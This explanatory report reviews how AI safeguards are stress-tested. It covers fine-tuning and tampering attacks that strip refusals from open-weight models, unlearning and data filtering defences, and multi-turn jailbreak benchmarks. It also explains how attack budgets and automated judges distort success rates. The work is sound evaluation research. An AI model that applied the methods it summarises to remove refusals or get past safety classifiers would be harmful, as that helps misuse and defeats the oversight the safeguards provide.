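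A model's behavior can change from one month to the next even if its name doesn't. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' results were stable between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

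## What changes when the attacker can alter the model's weights?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can put filters around it, suspend suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses it learns about. None of this protects an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can run it without filters, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules can't apply to weights that are already public. Attackers can repeat their attempts as often as they like on their own computers without anyone noticing, and the developer can't recall the copies.

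Attackers can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can undo its refusal training. Researchers call any change to a model's weights or internal activations "tampering", and they call a model tamper-resistant if such changes don't easily bring out harmful behaviour. Closed models are also vulnerable if their weights leak or the company lets customers fine-tune them.

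Researchers therefore measure effort in different units. They count training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. They also count the examples, the hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and the number of training set-ups an attacker tries. Step counts alone can be misleading, because one team may use 8 examples per step and another 64.

The UK AI Security Institute has said that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The figure comes from the published summary of Davies's talk. In the talk itself, Davies measured difficulty by expert time but gave no such number, saying only that there had been "much, much less progress" when attackers can manipulate the weights. If the ratio refers to time, five hours of work on a closed model would correspond to 20 minutes on an open one. Even that would understate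 the difference, because someone who removes a model's refusals once can use the altered copy for any request and give it to other people.

### Early claims of durability

In 2024, researchers proposed several ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Its designers tested it against 28 versions of the attack and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The paper presents TAR as the first method to prove robust in its designers' own red teaming.

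In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both defences using the designers' released models and code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training examples. With two of the three training settings they tried on RepNoise, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence.

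Qi and colleagues tested TAR with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. The defended model scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the other raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the three attacks, the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

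The designers reported a real outcome of an attack that sometimes fails, since their results fell within the range of the five new runs. But an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result, so the number of attempts matters, as it does with jailbreaks. If one run in three succeeds, five runs have an 87% chance of revealing the weakness.

### When the attack fails because of poor tuning

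Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR withstood some attacks. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, and they suspect that these changed the weights in ways that broke the model. A broken model scores badly on questions about weapons, so the test can't distinguish it from a well-protected one. When the team changed the settings to keep the early steps stable, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. The attacks were also more reliable with a widely used public training program than with the designers' own code.

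An attacker who saw training go wrong would adjust the settings and try again, so an evaluator who stops at the first failure is testing the safeguard only against attackers who give up easily.

The main results table in the TAR paper hides another weakness by averaging over 28 attacks. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and trains a small set of added parameters, largely defeated the defence in the paper's own tests. Only 2 of the 28 attacks used it, so it had little effect on the average. An attacker would choose LoRA, so the defence should be judged by its worst result.

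The defences also had not removed the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the model protected by RepNoise. In the model protected by TAR, the lost knowledge returned after fine-tuning on material that TAR's designers had wanted the model to keep. Neither dataset could have taught the models that knowledge. TAR also damaged the model's other abilities, cutting its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 74% to about 5%.

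### Tampering as a stronger test than prompting

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tampering directly with prompting. They made 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had lost hazardous biology knowledge, using eight methods of "unlearning", which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and the best versions from five of the unlearning methods.

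| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that RR had seemed to remove, although a test using only prompts would suggest that nearly all of it was gone. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the most resistant, but its models often produced text that wasn't fluent. The tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, including gradient attacks.

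Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests for closed models too, because a tester can't try prompts that nobody has invented yet. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models.

So a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand new prompts too, though the five exceptions show this isn't guaranteed. All 65 models also came from the same small original, so other models may behave differently. For a closed product, the test may exaggerate the danger because it leaves out the filters around the model.

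### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning can uncover hidden knowledge so easily, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

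The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid a defence that the team had added after training.

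The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $100, which would deter few people. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they argue that good training data is the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who had to assemble genuinely dangerous material might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. If so, the number of steps is a poor measure of this safeguard's strength, because it leaves out the attacker's main expense.

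An attacker may not need to teach the filtered models the missing subjects, because the models could answer questions about them when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt. A defence added after training prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that someone who already has the right passage may gain little from the model. They also doubt that filtering works against behaviour such as abusive language, which doesn't depend on precise facts.

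*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the main result. An attacker can, without any data or training, rewrite a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but it learns faster during fine-tuning. The researchers did this to a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions. It scored 69% on those questions. Without rewriting, the unfiltered model also scored 69%, and the filtered model scored 59%. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

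Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance came from how the weights happened to be written. Their evidence shows that the number of steps can change even when the model's knowledge doesn't, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless. On questions left out of training, the faster filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered model (54% versus 60%), though with only three runs of each, the gap may be due to chance. They also sped up only the filtered model in the headline comparison. The attacker already had suitable questions and answers to train on, so the experiment doesn't test what it takes to obtain dangerous data.

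### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

The *Deep Ignorance* models were research models, less capable than other open models of their size. OpenAI faced the question with a much more capable model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers acted as an expert attacker with OpenAI's own training tools and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

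Some further training easily removed the model's refusals. It then refused almost no harmful requests, and its general abilities were intact. The researchers therefore concentrated on what an attacker could do with the model once its safeguards were gone. They trained it to search the web for biology information and to solve hacking challenges, then compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

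The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did no better than o3 on any of the hacking tests, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Other open-weight models already came close to the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

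That conclusion depends on what else was available in mid-2025. The researchers had not given rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they had limited data and simple tools, so they may have underestimated what an attacker could eventually do with it. People who downloaded gpt-oss can still apply methods invented since then. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

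OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, apparently with little effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter tried to remove the subject entirely.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

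### The benchmarks of 2026

Two benchmarks published in 2026 are meant to make tampering tests comparable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each pairing of attack and model, a program tried 40 training set-ups and kept the most harmful result. To rule out broken models, the team counted the result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general exam. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. In smaller tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

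Hossain and colleagues also tested a defence called Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and training data that was only 2% harmful. After they tuned the defence, harmfulness on Qwen3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences and all three models in this experiment, whether or not the defences were tuned.

The weak attack is still relevant to a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model, because the company can limit the number of training steps and screen the data. Nobody can impose those limits on an open-weight model. TamperBench did not test filtered models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, so its results don't show whether such models would resist tampering any better.

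Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure a model throughout the attack instead of only at the end. Every 100 steps, they multiply its safety, S (the share of WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong), by its general capability, C (its average score on other tests). The tamper resistance integral adds up this product over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt.

A model whose safeguards last 400 steps therefore scores higher than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. The published scores fall between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the 500 steps. Of the 11 models tested, Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and Llama 3 8B with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model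 was probably failing to give usable answers.

The formula penalises that kind of failure, but it also favours a model that had little biology knowledge before the attack. Phi-3 Mini could have ranked first because it started with little of that knowledge, because it resisted the attack, or both. Measuring the change from each model's own starting score would better separate the two explanations.

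Both benchmarks and most defences focus on fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning, and success rates against the defended models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports almost the same range and says that such attacks take very little computing power.

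### What each kind of attacker can achieve

The table compares the attackers by what they used.

| Attacker's resources | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little computing power, no fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) | Models defended against fine-tuning | Success rates of 16% to 96% |
| Up to 16 steps and 128 examples (Che and colleagues) | Models after unlearning | Over 30 points of accuracy recovered wherever the model had stayed usable |
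| Five runs of each attack, 1,000 steps per run (Qi and colleagues) | TAR | Accuracy up from 25% to over 60% |
| 40 set-ups for each of nine attacks (Hossain and colleagues) | 21 open-weight models | Harmfulness above 0.74 on all of them |
| 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | Models trained on filtered text | Substantial resistance remained |
| A seven-figure computing budget (OpenAI) | gpt-oss | Almost no refusals, but biology scores mostly below o3's |

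Attackers needed very little budget to reach abilities the model already had and much more to add new ones, so the results don't improve steadily as the budget grows. Even OpenAI's researchers, who had the largest budget, got most of their improvement in biology from removing refusals and adding web search. In hacking, where the original gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, the extra training made little difference.

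The table omits the attacker with the fewest resources. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so someone with no training skills can download a copy with the refusals removed. That person needs almost no effort to break the safeguard, however many steps or GPU-hours the original work took.

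## How much of a measured difference comes from the test settings and the scoring?

A success rate can rise because the attacker is stronger or because the test is more lenient. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study which reported that its new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established gradient attack. The study collected 392 responses to each request for the new jailbreak and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, but it collected only one response to each request for the gradient attack. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

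Repetition alone can explain much of a jailbreak's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model's output set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that allowed about 50 attempts, the best had a success rate of 88% and most were below 60%. The two tests did not use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is approximate.

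Many of those 160 requests were also barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving as its developer intended, but the test counts those answers as failures.

### Equal budgets and shared judges

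Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured in *MT-JailBench* how much budgets and judges affect the ranking of five multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation. They first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target for each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges and three retries per message, and didn't let it restart after failing. They also recounted the successes, including only those on which three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

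| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| XTeaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and FITD fell from second place to last. On the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, Crescendo came first once the budgets and judges were the same.

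The attacks lost their advantage for different reasons. FITD lost 6 points when its budget shrank and 59 when all three judges had to agree, so most of its apparent strength came from a lenient judge. ActorBreaker lost 20 points with the smaller budget and 9 with the stricter scoring. A tester who equalised only the budgets would have ranked FITD first.

A judge may also give a higher success rate to the attack it was made for. The CoA and FITD judges usually reported similar success rates, but on the FITD attack, the CoA judge counted fewer than half as many successes as the FITD judge. Crescendo's results changed little under the stricter scoring, partly because Zhang and colleagues had already scored it with the strictest of the three judges.

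Both controls can bias the results. ActorBreaker and XTeaming normally start again with a different approach when one fails, so the ban on restarts removes part of their design. Requiring three judges to agree excludes many false successes, but it also excludes any real success that even one judge misses. If each judge independently missed 24% of real successes, all three would recognise only 44%. The last column is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often GPT-5 gives harmful answers. The ranking is also imprecise, because with 159 requests, chance could explain XTeaming's lead over Crescendo.

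The design of an attack still mattered after these corrections. Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks and found that the message writer made the most difference. They then combined Crescendo's message writer with XTeaming's methods for revising messages and deciding when to retry. With the same budget and judge, the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 39% of requests, compared with 25% for Crescendo and 33% for XTeaming.

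### Small samples and hidden settings

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines noise and bias at every stage of a test, beginning with the list of requests. Most public lists contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 42% to 58%. Two models tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The interval is also valid only if future requests resemble those on the list, and real attackers have no reason to make theirs similar.

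Technical settings that papers seldom report can matter as much. One is the chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Another is quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Beyer and colleagues ran the same gradient attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests, using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose:

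| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Default template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template | 77% |
| Meta's template, with weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message (the standing instructions before a conversation) | 47% |

With 100 requests, chance could explain the differences of 6 and 8 points, but it is very unlikely to explain the drop to 47%. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, a small programming error that mishandled one invisible spacing token cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 63%, making the model look considerably more robust.

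Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to about 25 points, and the gap depended on the attack and the model. The team had no human verdicts for these responses, so it couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

An OpenAI paper compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures from the paper's chart. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, which is no clear difference. The judge had wrongly flagged more of Claude's responses than o1's. Beyer and colleagues still accept the paper's overall findings, because it also used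 larger internal datasets.

Other researchers have since measured the problems with budgets and judges in *MT-JailBench*, and compared judges with people on a much larger scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Beyer and others have released AdversariaLLM, a shared toolbox that makes it easier to run different attacks in the same way. Small samples are still common. *MT-JailBench* used 159 requests and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 100.

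Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that a small test can be enough when the effect is large. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting from about 1% to above 95%, a change far too big to be sampling error. A five- or ten-point lead on a leaderboard needs much more evidence.

### How a judge's errors change the count

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. Let α be the true success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the judge misses and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If each request gets one attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected result is

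reported ASR = (1 − *m*)α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge misses 24% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. FAR.AI's red-teamers found roughly these rates when they checked the judge used for its leaderboard. The judge correctly flags 76 successes and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 failures, so it reports 94 successes. That total is close to the true 100 only because the 24 missed successes and 18 false ones almost cancel out, and nearly a fifth of the reported successes are false.

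The same judge is much less accurate when successes are rarer or more common:

| True successes in 1,000 attempts | Reported successes | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 72% |
| 100 | 94 | 19% |
| 500 | 390 | 3% |

With these error rates, the judge overstates true success rates below about 8% and understates those above it, which makes strong safeguards look weaker than they are and weak ones look stronger. The test would report 2% even if the true rate were zero, so a developer can't show a lower rate with this judge unless people check the flagged responses.

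A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

α = (reported ASR − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

In the example, (0.094 − 0.02)/0.74 recovers the true rate of 10%. The correction is accurate only if the estimates of *m* and *f* are, and both rates can change with the attack and the target. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% rather than the estimated 2%, the judge would count 112 successes, and the tester would calculate a rate of 12.4%.

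*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the choice of judge matters. Five people rated 1,361 responses to harmful requests, and the study compared their median ratings with the scores from nine automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). The study's own judge, StrongREJECT, scored responses only 0.01 higher on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. The HarmBench judge did almost as well.

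*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a much gloomier conclusion. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used a version of StrongREJECT to flag harmful responses. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than guessing.

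The arithmetic above helps reconcile the two results. Souly and colleagues included a model without safety training so that their sample would contain many harmful answers. The later study included Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which fail. If only 0.7% of responses were harmful, the judge in the worked example would also be right about only 22% of those it flagged. A judge can therefore do well on a balanced sample even though most of the successes it flags in a long attack are false.

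The comparison with a coin flip needs the same care, because the researchers discarded every response that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easy for most judges to classify. They tested the other judges only on the difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that those judges are wrong about half of all responses. It also doesn't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

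The errors were still large enough to change which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In the worked example, this would reduce 94 successes to 76, further from the true 100, because it removes the false successes without adding back the missed ones.

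Adding more judges does not reliably correct scoring errors, because for some requests the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

### Getting past a refusal and getting useful help

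Even a perfect judge has to apply some definition of success. An answer that doesn't refuse may still be vague, incoherent or wrong. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. In the published example, GPT-4 had appeared to start giving bomb-making instructions, but the full responses they obtained contained nothing anyone could use. StrongREJECT therefore gives a refusal zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are:

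score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A convincing answer can still be wrong, and most testers lack the expertise to check instructions for a weapon.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

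tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak)/original accuracy.

The second accuracy includes only questions that the model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy in this test fell by up to 26%.

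Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. A ranking of jailbreaks by success rate can therefore be the reverse of a ranking by how many correct answers they produce. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. A jailbreak that gets past its refusals 90% of the time but cuts its accuracy by 80%, to 18%, yields correct answers to 16% of questions. One that gets past them only 40% of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy yields correct answers to 36%.

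The tax was no lower for larger models in these tests, which covered versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in newer models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

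Averaged over the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The table shows each model's accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by its average accuracy with one.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (biology knowledge) | 82% → 55% | 90% → 88% |
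| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 54% → 38% | 67% → 67% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 48% → 33% | 72% → 67% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 65% → 39% | 92% → 87% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 58% → 40% | 97% → 73% |

CloningScenarios accounts for two-thirds of the points that Opus 4.6 lost. On the other four sets, its average loss was about 3 points.

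The percentages also understate how much ability the weaker model lost, because a model can get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its accuracy but 64% of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 lost 6% and 8% respectively, so correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models.

Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to understand a question once a jailbreak had altered it. That may explain why the trend is clear in their tests but absent from the earlier tests, which used different jailbreaks as well as different models. Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

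The average over 28 jailbreaks also matters less to an attacker than the best single jailbreak. Davies and colleagues' automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by about 2%. Versions that were better at getting past the classifiers didn't reduce accuracy any further.

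Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The researchers had adapted jailbreaks written for single questions, so one designed for agents might reduce the score less. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable without measuring the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

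## How do other fields of security rate strength against attackers with different means?

Like AI testers, engineers who build ciphers, safes and fingerprint readers can't try every attack, and they have faced this problem for much longer. Many of their ratings specify the effort or equipment that a product should withstand, so buyers can compare the rating with the attackers they expect. AI testers could adopt some of these methods, but others depend on conditions that AI safeguards don't meet.

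### Bits of security

Cryptographers express strength as a work factor, the number of basic operations an attacker needs to break a system. A system has *k* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For a sound cipher with a 128-bit secret key, the best known attack is only slightly faster than trying every key, which could take 2^128 attempts (about 3 × 10^38).

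RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, has far fewer bits of security than its keys have bits. An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor N, which means finding those primes, can read the owner's messages and forge their signature. The fastest known method for large keys on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve. Its work grows roughly in proportion to

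exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, while decryption takes only about eight times as long. US government guidance rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security, which means it is about as strong as an ordinary cipher with a 112-bit key. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits.

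To price an attack, someone still has to convert its operations into money, as Bernstein (2026) did for a hypothetical quantum computer attacking elliptic-curve keys, a common alternative to RSA. One research team estimated that the attack would need 2^29 quantum bits (qubits) for a third of an hour, and another estimated that each qubit would use 6 watts. Together, these estimates imply 2^30 watt-hours, or about $100,000 of electricity, plus the cost of building the machine. Bernstein adds that more analysis could raise or lower these numbers.

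### Ratings that name the attacker

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), scores an attack on five factors. The table shows the two ends of each factor's scale and one value in between.

| What the attack needs | Lowest score | Middle value | Highest score |
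|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 4 (up to a month) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 6 (expert) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 7 (sensitive) | 11 (critical) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 4 (moderate) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) | 9 (several custom-made tools) |

The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works, and the lowest total decides the product's rating. A product needs a total of at least 10 to resist an attacker with "basic" potential and at least 25 to resist one with "high" potential.

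On this scale, the UK AI Security Institute's fastest and slowest published breaks of safeguards against biological misuse would score about the same, although one took 10 minutes and the other took seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both times score zero, and the attacker's expertise scores 6 points. With ordinary equipment and public information, the total is 6 in either case, so both models would fail. If the evaluator counted the expert's own attack software as specialised equipment, the total would be 10, just enough for the lowest pass.

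The points are also judgments about how different kinds of effort compare. The scale gives expertise 6 points and a month of work 4, but nobody has shown that hiring an expert takes more effort than working an extra month. A total of 20 therefore doesn't mean that an attack takes twice as much effort as one that scores 10. The scheme sorts products into broad classes, and its main benefit is that it makes different laboratories consider the same five factors.

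UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, rates safes by how long they withstand attack and which tools the testers may use. A safe is rated TL-15 if its door withstands 15 minutes of attack with listed tools, including hand tools and portable electric drills. For TL-30, the testers get 30 minutes and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Tests for higher ratings add cutting torches and, for one rating, explosives. Only time spent working on the safe counts toward the limit, not planning or rest.

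A TL-15 rating does not cover attacks with a torch or attacks that last longer than 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes of resistance may be enough if an alarm brings the police within ten. An unguarded safe in an empty building would need a different rating, even if the burglar and tools were the same.

Biometric systems, which recognise faces or fingerprints, have to detect spoofs such as a photograph held up to the camera. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, sorts spoofs into three levels. A layperson can make a level A spoof, such as a printed photograph, within a day using standard equipment. A level B spoof takes some skill and up to a week, and a level C spoof, such as a realistic silicone mask, takes an expert more than a week.

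The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, requires a separate error rate for each type of spoof. When testers summarise the types that need similar effort, they report the worst rate instead of the average. A face scanner that rejects every photograph but accepts half of all paper masks therefore can't get a good score by being tested mostly on photographs. The same rule would have revealed TAR's weakness to LoRA fine-tuning, which its published average hid.

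### Stronger tools, weaker passwords

Researchers often measure a password's strength by the number of guesses a cracking program needs to find it. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) asked whether these counts match what a professional can do. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, they compared two popular cracking programs and two statistical guessing methods with professionals from a security company who attacked the same passwords.

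In their usual default settings, the automated methods made passwords look stronger than they were. The professionals, who adjusted their approach as they worked, did better than any single automated method. But the researchers could approximate the professionals' results by configuring all four methods carefully and using the lowest guess count that any of them achieved for each password:

guesses needed = min(g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄).

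Well-configured methods usually gave the same result when researchers compared large sets of passwords. Results for individual passwords were less reliable because the methods differed in how well they handled features such as a symbol in place of a letter. A single good tool is therefore more reliable for a company choosing between two password policies than for a website's strength meter rating one customer's password.

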